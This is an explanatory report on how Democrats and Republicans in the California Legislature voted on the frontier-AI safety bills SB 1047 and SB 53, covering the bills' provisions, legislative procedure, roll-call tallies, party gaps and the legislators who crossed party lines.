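# How Democrats and Republicans in the California Legislature voted on SB 1047 and SB 53

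## What were the two bills, and how does a California vote work?

SB 1047 and SB 53 were California Senate Bills (SBs) on catastrophic risk from the most capable artificial intelligence models, often called frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers throughout, so they could have passed either bill without Republican votes.

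### What SB 1047 and SB 53 required

The final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from criminal conduct by a model under little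 human oversight; or something comparably grave. It forbade release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, whistleblower protections, and identity checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, one day before the deadline given by the law firm Pillsbury (2024), and the Legislature did not override him.

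SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a tracking site's copy of the enacted text, the law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, drops its cost test, and puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or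 within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and may not retaliate against covered employees who raise concerns. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties against large developers, of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

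Goodwin, another law firm, calls SB 1047 the stricter version, and the two texts support that. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, SB 1047's highest penalties would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one (author's arithmetic), compared with $1 million under SB 53. The bills also had much in common, including a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but they differed enough that a legislator could oppose the first and support the second without changing their mind about AI safety.

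### How a Senate bill becomes law

A bill must pass both chambers, the 80-seat Assembly and the 40-seat Senate, and a Senate bill starts in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a page on a legislative tracking service, lists every step for SB 53. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. It went to two policy committees, which judge what a bill would do. A committee may amend a bill, stop it, or send it on with a recommendation of "do pass". The Governmental Organization Committee approved SB 53 on 25 March, and the Judiciary Committee approved it on 8 April.

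Bills with a cost to the state then go to the chamber's Appropriations Committee. The committee places bills with significant costs on a holding list, called the suspense file, and decides on them together at a later hearing. A bill that the committee holds at that hearing normally goes no further that year. The committee therefore votes on these bills twice, and the first vote only postpones the decision. The Senate committee placed SB 53 on suspense by 6 votes to 0 on 21 April 2025 and released it, with amendments, on 23 May. A year earlier, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the committee had placed SB 1047 on suspense by 7 votes to 0. Neither suspense vote belongs in a count of support for the bills, because a member who intends to kill a bill can still vote to postpone it.

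SB 53 reached the Senate floor for third reading on 28 May 2025. It then went through a similar series of committees in the Assembly: Judiciary on 1 July, Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July, and Appropriations, which placed it on the suspense file on 20 August and released it on 29 August. The Assembly amended the bill on the floor on 5 September, and it went back to Privacy and Consumer Protection, which approved the new text on 11 September. The full Assembly passed it the next day.

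When the Assembly amends a Senate bill, the Senate must vote again on whether to accept the changes. This vote, called concurrence, is the Senate's only floor vote on the bill's final wording, and its earlier vote may have been on a quite different text. Senators first approved SB 53 in May 2025, before a rewrite in July added most of the duties on developers. The concurrence vote came on 13 September. (LegiScan's list of roll calls also shows it under 12 September, with identical totals, but there was only one vote.) SB 1047 also changed after the Senate first passed it on 21 May 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions dated between 5 June and 22 August.

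Floor debate can be brief. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an entry in a database of legislative hearings, lists 15 minutes of discussion of the bill on the Assembly floor on 28 August 2024 and 2 minutes in the Senate the next day. The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had discussed it for 55 minutes and the Judiciary Committee for 42, so the committee record is more likely to include members' reasons for their votes.

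Once both chambers agree on a text, the bill goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

Bill numbers start again with every two-year session, so a search for SB 53 can turn up the wrong bill. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, includes a message that the Senate had just concurred in amendments to "Senate Bill No. 53". That was an unrelated bill from the 2023–24 session. Wiener introduced his SB 53 in January 2025.

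### Why a missing vote counts against a bill

To pass, each of Wiener's bills needed a majority of each house's full membership, which is 41 ayes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, no matter how many members vote. GovBuddy's copy of SB 53 carries the official label "Vote: MAJORITY". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of SB 1047, marks that bill as not urgent. Urgency bills take effect immediately and need a two-thirds vote.

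Under this rule, an Assembly bill needs 41 ayes to pass, even when seats are vacant. A bill with 40 ayes fails even if no one votes no. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, whether the member was ill, in another room or reluctant to take a side.

A record of "not voting" also doesn't establish that a member was away. On 28 August 2024, 77 Assembly members answered the morning roll, and two others were on sick leave. Later that day the Assembly gave final approval to Assembly Bill 2347, an unrelated bill on court procedure, by 52 to 16. Nine of the 77 therefore have no recorded vote on it (author's arithmetic), though some may have left the chamber by then. LegiScan's SB 53 page nonetheless lists every member without a recorded vote under "Abs", for absent, and none under "NV". That includes the 14 Assembly members without a vote on the bill's passage. Official vote pages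 use the more neutral NVR, "no vote recorded".

### Votes added and changed after the result

The Assembly lets members add or change votes after the presiding officer announces the result, but the Senate generally does not, according to the rules quoted in *Vote Changes in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2022). An Assembly member may add a missed vote or change a vote later on the same legislative day if nobody objects and the outcome stays the same. A member changing a vote must first announce the change to the Assembly. Senators may change a vote only before the result is announced, for instance when the presiding officer lifts a call (a procedure that holds a vote open while absent members arrive). After the announcement, only the President pro Tempore (the Senate's leader) and the Minority Floor Leader may add a vote, and only one they missed that day because of their leadership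 duties.

Micheli wrote before either bill existed. The California State Senate adopts its rules each session, and did so for 2025–26 in *Senate Resolution No. 4* (2025), so his account is a guide to Senate practice in 2025 but not proof of it.

The Assembly Journal of 28 August 2024 includes examples of this practice. Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat, moved from aye to not voting on a bill about alcoholic beverages, and James Gallagher, a Republican, moved from no to aye on an employment bill. The Journal prints the roll with these changes made and notes them underneath, so Lowenthal's name is missing from the ayes on the alcohol bill. A reporter who accurately wrote down the total from the floor could therefore have a figure a vote or two away from the official one. Some positions on an Assembly roll also come from members who already knew the result.

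### Seats held by each party

| Floor vote | Democrats | Republicans | Vacant | Ayes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate third reading, 21 May 2024 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 21 |
| SB 1047, Assembly third reading, 28 August 2024 | 62 | 17 | 1 | 41 |
| SB 1047, Senate concurrence, 29 August 2024 | 31 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| SB 53, Senate third reading, 28 May 2025 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 21 |
| SB 53, Assembly third reading, 12 September 2025 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 41 |
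| SB 53, Senate concurrence, 13 September 2025 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 21 |

The number of Democrats in the Senate fell by one in the summer of 2024 because Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil became a Republican.

The 2025 Assembly figures are based on the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 2 December, the first day of the new session. It records 59 votes for the Democratic candidate for Speaker and 19 for the Republican, and one more Democrat took the oath later that day, making 60 Democrats and 19 Republicans. The 80th seat was vacant because its winner, Vince Fong, stayed in Congress. LegiScan's totals include 80 members by 12 September 2025, and the table counts the 80th as a Republican because both candidates in that district's November contest were Republicans. The 2025 Senate split of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans is the generally published figure, but the evidence for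 it here is weaker because LegiScan's totals show 40 senators at both votes without giving their parties.

Democrats could have passed both bills without Republican votes, even if many of their own members had withheld an aye. In the Assembly, 21 of the 62 Democrats could have done so in August 2024 and the other 41 would still have passed SB 1047. For SB 53, the figure was 19 of 60. In the Senate, Democrats could spare 10 members at the 2024 concurrence vote and 9 in 2025 (author's arithmetic throughout).

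### Partisan coding and the party gap

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see an issue as belonging to one party, so that politicians take sides on it by party. Gun control is a familiar American example. The party gap is a rough way to look for the result of partisan coding in votes. It is the percentage of Democrats voting aye minus the percentage of Republicans voting aye. The gap is 100 points if every Democrat and no Republican votes aye, zero if the parties support a bill at the same rate, and negative if Republicans support it more.

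Each percentage can be a share of all of a party's members or only of those who voted, and the choice can matter a great deal. For example, an invented chamber might have 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, with many members of both parties recording no vote.

| | Ayes | Noes | Not voting | Ayes as share of all members | Ayes as share of those who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 24 | 0 | 6 | 80% | 100% |
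| Republicans | 3 | 1 | 6 | 30% | 75% |
| Party gap | | | | 50 points | 25 points |

Leaving out the non-voters halves the gap here, but in other cases it can widen it. If the four Republicans who voted had split one aye to three noes, the gap would have been 70 points among all members and 75 among those who voted.

Each way of calculating a party's percentage has a weakness. Counting all members fits the rule for passage, because not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it treats a senator in the hospital as if she had chosen not to support the bill. Counting only those who voted avoids that problem, but the percentage can then depend on very few people. If four Republicans vote, one of them switching sides changes the party's percentage by 25 points.

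## How did each party vote on SB 1047?

Most Democrats voted for SB 1047 in its two final floor votes, but only 3 of the Legislature's 26 Republicans did. Republican opposition appeared late. In the first five votes on the bill's merits, between April and mid-June 2024, legislators cast 65 ayes and one no. In the two floor votes at the end of August, they cast 25 noes, 17 of them Republican (author's arithmetic).

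The figures below run in the order aye, no, no recorded vote.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary | 9–0–2 | – | – |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0–5 | 9–0–2 | 2–0–3 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations, to place on suspense file | 7–0–0 | 5–0–0* | 2–0–0* |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | 5–0–2 | 5–0–0 | 0–0–2 |
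| 21 May | Senate third reading | 32–1–7 | – | – |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–0–3 | 8–0–0 | 0–0–3 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1–2 | – | – |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11–3–1 | 11–0–0* | 0–3–1* |
| 28 August | Assembly third reading | 48–16–15 | 46–7–9 | 2–9–6 |
| 29 August | Senate concurrence | 30–9–1 | 29–1–1 | 1–8–0 |

*Inferred from the committee's membership.

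LegiScan's *Votes* lists the bill's roll calls and gives the totals up to 2 July. The later totals are from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a history of the bill on FastDemocracy, another tracking site. A dash means that these sources give a vote's total but not its party breakdown. The party figures in the last two rows are the author's count from the named votes. The Assembly Appropriations Committee also placed the bill on its suspense file on 7 August, but FastDemocracy gives no tally for that step.

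### Committee votes

SB 1047 did best among Republicans on 23 April, in the Senate Governmental Organization Committee. LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows two Republicans voting aye, none voting no and three without a recorded vote. Everyone who voted said aye, so the party gap was zero among those who voted and 41.8 points among all members. One of the five senators counted as Republicans may have been a Democrat at the time, as explained below, but at least one Republican supported the bill.

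Three weeks later, the two Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, recorded no vote on the bill, according to *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), a page on the legislative tracking site Open States. All five Democrats voted aye. Ten days earlier, on 6 May, every member of the committee had voted to put the bill on the suspense file. Unless the membership changed in those ten days, that included Jones and Seyarto, which shows why a vote to put a bill on the suspense file does not count as support for it.

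The three Republicans on the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover) also had no recorded vote on 18 June, according to the Open States page *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The eight members who voted aye were all Democrats, although the page leaves Liz Ortega's party blank. Ten weeks later, on the Assembly floor, all three Republicans voted no. Six of the eight Democrats voted aye again, Jacqui Irwin switched to no, and Ortega was on sick leave.

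The first no vote in any committee came on 2 July, in Assembly Judiciary. Three more followed on 15 August in Assembly Appropriations, where the bill received 11 ayes. Open States lists 11 Democrats and 4 Republicans on that committee, so unless a Republican voted aye, every Democrat did. A Republican aye is unlikely, because all four Republicans (Dixon, Jim Patterson, Kate Sanchez and Tri Ta) voted no on the floor 13 days later. The table therefore shows this as an inferred party-line vote.

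The six committee votes on the bill's merits totaled 53 ayes, 4 noes and 15 missing votes (author's arithmetic). Counting only the noes in June would have made the bill appear to have almost no opponents.

### The Assembly vote of 28 August

The California State Assembly's Journal lists 48 ayes and 16 noes. The other 15 of the 79 sitting members have no recorded vote. The names are listed by party below.

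| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Aye | 46 members | 2: Mathis, Waldron |
| No | 7: Bains, Irwin, Low, McCarty, Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas, Valencia | 9: Alanis, Davies, Dixon, Hoover, Jim Patterson, Joe Patterson, Sanchez, Ta, Wallis |
| No recorded vote | 9: Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Cervantes, Jackson, Nguyen, Ortega, Quirk-Silva, Rodriguez, Villapudua | 6: Chen, Dahle, Essayli, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey |

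Among all members, 74.2 percent of Democrats and 11.8 percent of Republicans voted aye, a gap of 62.4 points. Among those who voted, the figures were 86.8 and 18.2 percent, a gap of 68.6 points. Excluding non-voters raises the Democratic percentage more than the Republican one because it removes nine Democrats who would otherwise count as not voting aye.

Democrats cast five more ayes than the 41 needed for passage, so the bill would have passed the Assembly without Mathis and Waldron. The Assembly vote was six ayes short of the 54 needed to override a veto. The Senate's 30 ayes the next day exceeded the 27 needed for an override there.

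A second list in the Journal shows that members added 14 votes on SB 1047 at the end of the day. Seven Democrats added ayes: Alvarez, Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Calderon, Maienschein, McKinnor and Wicks. Seven members added noes: the Democrats Bains, Irwin, Low, McCarty, Petrie-Norris and Luz Rivas, and the Republican Jim Patterson. When the presiding officer closed the vote, there were therefore seven fewer Democratic ayes, six fewer Democratic noes and one fewer Republican no than on the final roll.

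| | Democrats | Republicans | Total | Gap, all members | Gap, those who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll closed | 39–1–22 | 2–8–7 | 41–9–29 | 51.1 points | 77.5 points |
| Votes added | 7 ayes, 6 noes | 0 ayes, 1 no | 7 ayes, 7 noes | | |
| Final roll | 46–7–9 | 2–9–6 | 48–16–15 | 62.4 points | 68.6 points |

The roll closed with exactly the 41 ayes the bill needed. Only one Democrat, Avelino Valencia, had voted no by then. The other six Democratic noes were added after the bill had passed, when they could no longer affect the result. They still show the position those members wanted on record, but they are weaker evidence that the members were willing to defeat a bill by a senator from their own party. The seven late ayes call for the same caution, since they didn't affect the result either. Members added votes on most of the day's bills, so a late vote on this one was not unusual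 in itself.

When the roll closed, SB 1047 had exactly the 41 ayes it needed, including two from Republicans. It could still have passed without those two, because seven more Democrats were ready to vote aye and the presiding officer could have kept the roll open for them.

The added votes also widened the party gap among all members by 11 points, because seven more Democrats supported the bill. But among members who voted, the gap narrowed by 9 points, because six more Democrats opposed it. Using the first count would therefore make Democrats look less supportive as a share of all members, and far more united as a share of those who voted.

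### Why news reports gave different totals

The most common unofficial figure, 41 votes in favour and nine against, was the count when voting closed, before members added their votes. It appears in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and in the press report summarised in the Benton Institute's *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom*. The figure is accurate for the vote that passed the bill, but it leaves out six of the seven Democratic no votes.

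KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gives two different vote totals, 41–9 in a photo caption and 41–16 in the article. The second combines the ayes from when voting closed with the noes from the final roll. KQED updated the article the next morning, and the most likely explanation is that someone corrected one number but not the other.

The 49–15 figure comes from *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued on the day of the vote. The official roll also has 64 votes, but the tally is 48–16. A miscount is a more likely explanation than a member switching from aye to no after the release went out, because the Journal has no note of such a switch under SB 1047.

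Two other figures are harder to explain. Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gives 45–15, which could be a count taken while members were still adding votes. However, the article is not a strong source for the vote, because it appeared on 11 September and described the Senate's final vote, held on 29 August, as still to come. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gives 41–7. Adding votes can only raise the number of noes, so the count could not have fallen from nine noes to seven. The figure is either a mistake or was read from the board before the roll closed.

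The Senate's concurrence vote has a smaller discrepancy. The official total is 30–9, but Bloomberg Law and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, both reported 29–9. Bloomberg Law published its article at 11:30 that morning, California time, so the thirtieth aye may have been cast after reporters and staff recorded the total. If it was cast after the result was announced, the Senate rules Micheli describes imply that one of the chamber's two party leaders cast it.

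These differences affect any count of dissent, but not whether the bill passed. The official rolls are the right source for that count.

### The Senate between May and August

The Senate voted on SB 1047 twice, three months apart, with the same 40 members. Ayes fell from 32 to 30, noes rose from 1 to 9, and the number of senators without a recorded vote fell from 7 to 1. Most of the new noes therefore came from senators who had no recorded vote in May.

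At least six Republican senators moved to no between the May and August votes, from either an aye or no recorded vote. Eight Republicans voted no in August, and all but Alvarado-Gil, who was then a Democrat, had also been Republicans in May. Only one senator of either party voted no in May, so at least six of those seven must have moved. Jones and Seyarto both withheld their votes in committee on 16 May. At least one of them voted no on the floor in August, since only one Republican voted aye and none missed the vote.

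At least one senator also switched from aye in May to no in August. Of the nine senators who voted no in August, at least eight had not voted no in May, and only seven senators had no recorded vote in May. The totals do not show whether that senator was a Republican, a Democrat or Alvarado-Gil.

The gap between the shares of Democratic and Republican senators who voted aye widened from May to August only if at least two Republicans supported the bill in May. The bill received 32 ayes in May, when the Senate had 32 Democrats. If every aye came from a Democrat, the gap among all members was 100 points. It was 84.4 points if 31 Democrats and one Republican voted aye, and 68.8 points if 30 Democrats and two Republicans did. In August, 29 of 31 Democrats and 1 of 9 Republicans voted aye, a gap of 82.4 points (author's calculations).

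At least one Republican senator may have voted for the bill in May. In Wiener's press release of 28 August, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, praised "the bipartisan floor vote in both houses". The Senate's only floor vote by that date was the one in May. But Gandhi was a supporter of the bill and didn't name any senators.

Senate Republicans therefore mainly changed how they expressed their position. When all members are counted, a Republican who went from not voting to voting no withheld support both times. A recorded no still shows more clearly where a senator stood.

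Three things happened between the votes that might explain it: Wiener amended the bill, opponents lobbied against it, and it became famous.

According to KQED, Wiener dropped a planned division of the state's Department of Technology that would have overseen the law. He also narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurs, though the final text still covered imminent threats to public safety. Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom at a time of large budget deficits. Both changes should have made the bill easier to accept for senators who disliked regulation or state spending. More Republicans voted no anyway, so these amendments are a poor explanation for the shift. Senators could have objected to something else in the new text, but the revisions generally made the bill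 less strict.

Lobbying and publicity fit the timing better. In July the AI company Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it could not support the bill without amendments. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, argued that it would stifle open-source AI, in a post that drew more than a million views. Elon Musk came out in favour on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. On the day of that vote, Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that national figures had both criticised and praised the bill. Senators could let the bill go by without comment in May, when it was obscure, but national newspapers were covering it when they voted in August.

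But the politicians who led the public opposition were Democrats. KQED names former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Silicon Valley representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, and San Francisco Mayor London Breed, who was usually an ally of Wiener's. If legislators had followed the best-known figures in their own party, Democrats should have moved away from the bill more than Republicans did. Some Assembly Democrats did vote no, but in the Senate 29 of 31 Democrats voted with Wiener, while Republicans moved into open opposition. The timing is consistent with publicity pushing Republicans to take a side, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them opposed the bill. They may have disliked it all along.

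### Marie Alvarado-Gil's change of party

Alvarado-Gil switched to the Republican Party in August 2024 and voted no on 29 August. The count above of six Republicans who turned against the bill leaves her out, because her switch doesn't show that Republican opinion changed.

She has a small effect on the August party gap.

| How Alvarado-Gil is counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, all members | Gap, those who voted |
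|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, as on the day | 29–1–1 | 1–8–0 | 82.4 points | 85.6 points |
| Left out | 29–1–1 | 1–7–0 | 81.0 points | 84.2 points |
| Democrat, as in May | 29–2–1 | 1–7–0 | 78.1 points | 81.0 points |

The gap between the parties stays close to 80 points whether she is counted as a Democrat or a Republican. Her vote is also weak evidence of whether AI safety had become a party issue, since she might have opposed the bill as a Democrat too, or joined her new colleagues on a matter she cared little about.

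Older votes are a larger problem, because a tracking site may apply a senator's current party to every vote she has ever cast. A copy of an Open States roll call from April 2024 lists Alvarado-Gil as a Democrat. A later copy of an Open States roll call on another bill lists her as the only Republican among 32 ayes. If the Senate took that vote before August, no Republican voted for the bill, and the new label makes the vote look bipartisan.

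The party counts for SB 1047 may have the same problem. LegiScan's party figures for the Governmental Organization Committee come from a copy made in September 2024, after Alvarado-Gil's switch. If she sat on the committee in April, the copy counts her as one of its five Republicans, and she could be one of the two Republican ayes. In that case, only one Republican voted for the bill there. Party labels applied after August would also be wrong for the May floor vote, because they would show 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans in a chamber that then had 32 and 8.

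### Was the vote bipartisan?

In the final votes on SB 1047, 2 of 17 Assembly Republicans and 1 of 9 Republican senators supported the bill, or 11.5 percent of the party's legislators. Another 17 Republicans voted against it, and 6 did not vote. Wiener's office described both votes as bipartisan, which is correct if the term requires only one Republican aye vote, but not if it requires support from a substantial share of each party.

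In the Assembly, the no votes were more mixed by party than the aye votes. Democrats cast 7 of the 16 noes (44 percent), while Republicans cast only 2 of the 48 ayes (4 percent). This is partly because a chamber with 62 Democrats and 17 Republicans will tend to have Democrats on both sides of a question. Still, the Assembly did not divide cleanly by party. The Senate came closer to doing so, with eight Republicans and one Democrat voting no.

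The Rice index, which measures how united a party was, shows the same difference between the chambers. It is the difference between a party's ayes and noes divided by their sum, so 1 means that everyone who voted took the same side and 0 means an even split. Democrats scored 0.74 in the Assembly and 0.93 in the Senate, while Republicans scored 0.64 in the Assembly and 0.78 in the Senate. The index leaves out members without a recorded vote, including nine Assembly Democrats, so it overstates how fully the Assembly's Democrats backed the bill.

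LegiScan labels SB 1047 a "Partisan Bill", referring to its four sponsors, all Democrats: Wiener and his co-authors Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern. Neither this label nor the word "bipartisan" in Wiener's press releases shows how the two parties voted.

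## Who crossed party lines on SB 1047, and why?

Eleven legislators voted against most of their party on SB 1047 in August 2024: eight Democrats voted no and three Republicans voted aye. We found a stated reason for only one of them, the Republican Devon Mathis. For the other ten, the best available evidence of motive is what they had in common. Democrats running for another office were more likely than other Democrats to vote no, and all three Republicans who voted aye were about to leave the Legislature.

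### The eight Democrats who voted no

The districts and candidacies below, and those used later in this section, are the ones generally published for the 2024 elections.

| Member | District | Other office sought in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jasmeet Bains | 35th Assembly, Kern County | None |
| Jacqui Irwin | 42nd Assembly, Thousand Oaks | None |
| Evan Low | 26th Assembly, Silicon Valley | U.S. House, 16th District (lost) |
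| Kevin McCarty | 6th Assembly, Sacramento | Mayor of Sacramento (won) |
| Cottie Petrie-Norris | 73rd Assembly, Irvine | None |
| Luz Rivas | 43rd Assembly, San Fernando Valley | U.S. House, 29th District (won) |
| Avelino Valencia | 68th Assembly, Anaheim and Santa Ana | None |
| Josh Becker | 13th Senate, the peninsula south of San Francisco | None |

No public explanation from any of the eight was found. The closest is a second-hand account from Jim Wood, a Democrat who supported the bill. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024), he told the chamber that lobbyists had urged some of his colleagues to wait for the federal government to act. He named no one, so his remark shows that the argument was circulating but not whom it persuaded. Steve Bennett, who presented the bill for Wiener, had just argued that nobody would take this step if California didn't.

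At least three of the eight supported other bills to regulate AI. Irwin had her own bill to make developers disclose the data they use to train their systems, and she had voted for SB 1047 in committee in June. San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate* describes her as a former engineer who may be the Legislature's top expert on the technology industry and is occasionally its champion. Becker wrote SB 942, which requires large providers to label AI-generated content and offer a free tool for detecting it. McCarty presented another senator's bill on sexually explicit AI images to the Assembly. SB 942 and the bill McCarty presented each had 48 ayes and no noes when the roll closed, shortly before the Assembly took up SB 1047.

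Becker also defended state regulation in July 2025, when the U.S. Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a federal budget bill. He welcomed the decision and said states needed flexibility while there was no strong federal standard, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). That makes it less likely that he voted no because he thought AI was a matter for Congress, though he may have changed his mind in the meantime.

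Irwin's and Becker's own bills relied on disclosure, so they may have thought Wiener's bill was too strict, but no statement from either confirms this.

### Three possible explanations

Democrats might have voted no because they represented a technology district, belonged to the party's business-friendly wing, or were campaigning for another office. A fair test of each explanation also counts the Democrats who had the same trait and voted aye, because any of the three can look convincing if checked only against the members who voted no. The counts below cover the 62 Assembly Democrats, who cast seven of the eight noes (author's arithmetic).

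| Trait | Aye | No | No recorded vote | Share voting no | Share voting no among other Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District in San Francisco or Silicon Valley | 7 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| On the November ballot for another office | 5 | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 7.5% |

#### A technology district

Representing a technology district explains almost none of the Democratic no votes in the Assembly. Low voted no, but seven other Democrats from San Francisco, the peninsula and the San Jose area voted aye: Marc Berman, Matt Haney, Ash Kalra, Alex Lee, Diane Papan, Gail Pellerin and Phil Ting. Berman's district includes Palo Alto and Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. Counting Irvine as a technology area would add Petrie-Norris to the noes, but Santa Monica, which also has technology companies, should then count too, and its member, Rick Chavez Zbur, voted aye.

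Only two Democrats in the Senate did not vote aye. One was Becker, who comes from Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley. But Wiener represents San Francisco, and at least one of the two senators from the San Jose and Fremont areas, Dave Cortese and Aisha Wahab, must have voted aye.

#### The business-friendly Democrats

The Legislature has an informal group of business-friendly Democrats, often called the moderate caucus. Its members may have been more likely to oppose SB 1047 because the state's main business lobby, the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. After the veto, the Chamber called the bill's restrictions on AI development "unworkable" (CalChamber, 2024).

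No list of the group's members in August 2024 was found, so their votes can't be counted. But only 16 Assembly Democrats did not vote aye, so if the group had 20 members in the Assembly, at least four voted for the bill. Membership could still have made a no vote much more likely, but this explanation remains untested.

#### A campaign for another office

Nine Assembly Democrats were on the November ballot for a different office. Low, McCarty and Luz Rivas voted no. Laura Friedman, Tim Grayson, Brian Maienschein, Eloise Gómez Reyes and Akilah Weber voted aye, and Sabrina Cervantes was on sick leave. These candidates were more than four times as likely as other Assembly Democrats to vote no, although most voted aye.

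This pattern could be due to chance. If seven of the 62 Democrats had been picked at random to vote no, three or more would have been candidates about 6 percent of the time. Testing several explanations also made it likely that one would look better than the rest by chance.

The two candidates for Congress who voted no were running for the seats of representatives who had signed a letter to Newsom on 15 August opposing the bill. Low was running for Anna Eshoo's seat and Rivas for Tony Cárdenas's. Friedman, who voted aye, was running for the seat of Adam Schiff, who had not signed the letter. Low and Rivas may have wanted to stay close to the people they hoped to replace, or to the same donors, but three candidates are too few to show that.

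Six Democrats added no votes after the bill had passed, including all three no voters who were running for other offices. A candidate might welcome the chance to go on record this way, but the other three, Bains, Irwin and Petrie-Norris, were running only for re-election.

Four of the eight Democrats (Bains, Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia) did not come from San Francisco or Silicon Valley and did not seek another office, so neither of the two traits that can be counted explains their votes.

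### The three Republicans who voted aye

Mathis represented the 33rd Assembly District, around Visalia in the Central Valley, and was not seeking re-election. Marie Waldron represented the 75th Assembly District, in inland San Diego County, and Scott Wilk represented the 21st Senate District, north of Los Angeles. Waldron and Wilk had both reached their term limits. None of the three appears to have sought another office that year.

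Mathis spoke for the bill on the Assembly floor. According to the CalMatters transcript, he said it was time that "big tech plays by some kind of a rule" and dismissed the claim that the bill would stop the industry's growth. He compared its requirements to guard rails and said he wanted to avoid failures of the power grid or water systems. His arguments about corporate responsibility and public safety were close to the ones Democrats made for the bill.

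No reason was found for Waldron's or Wilk's vote. Earlier that afternoon, Waldron had spoken for SB 966, a bill to license pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug coverage for insurers. She said they had grown "too big and too powerful to not have state regulation". She and Mathis co-authored the bill, so both were willing to regulate large companies. But nobody had voted against SB 966 when the roll closed, so supporting it did not set them apart from other Republicans.

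The three Republicans who voted aye, Mathis, Waldron and Wilk, were all leaving office that year without running for anything else. So were Jim Patterson and Brian Dahle, who voted no. None of the other 21 Republicans voted aye. If three of the 26 Republicans were picked at random, all three would come from this group of five about once in 260 draws (author's arithmetic). That figure overstates the evidence, because the trait was chosen after looking at the three names. Still, leaving office could have made an aye vote easier, since a legislator with no campaign ahead has less to fear from party leaders, donors and primary voters. If so, other Republicans may have liked the bill more than the roll call indicates.

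### Democratic opposition outside the Legislature

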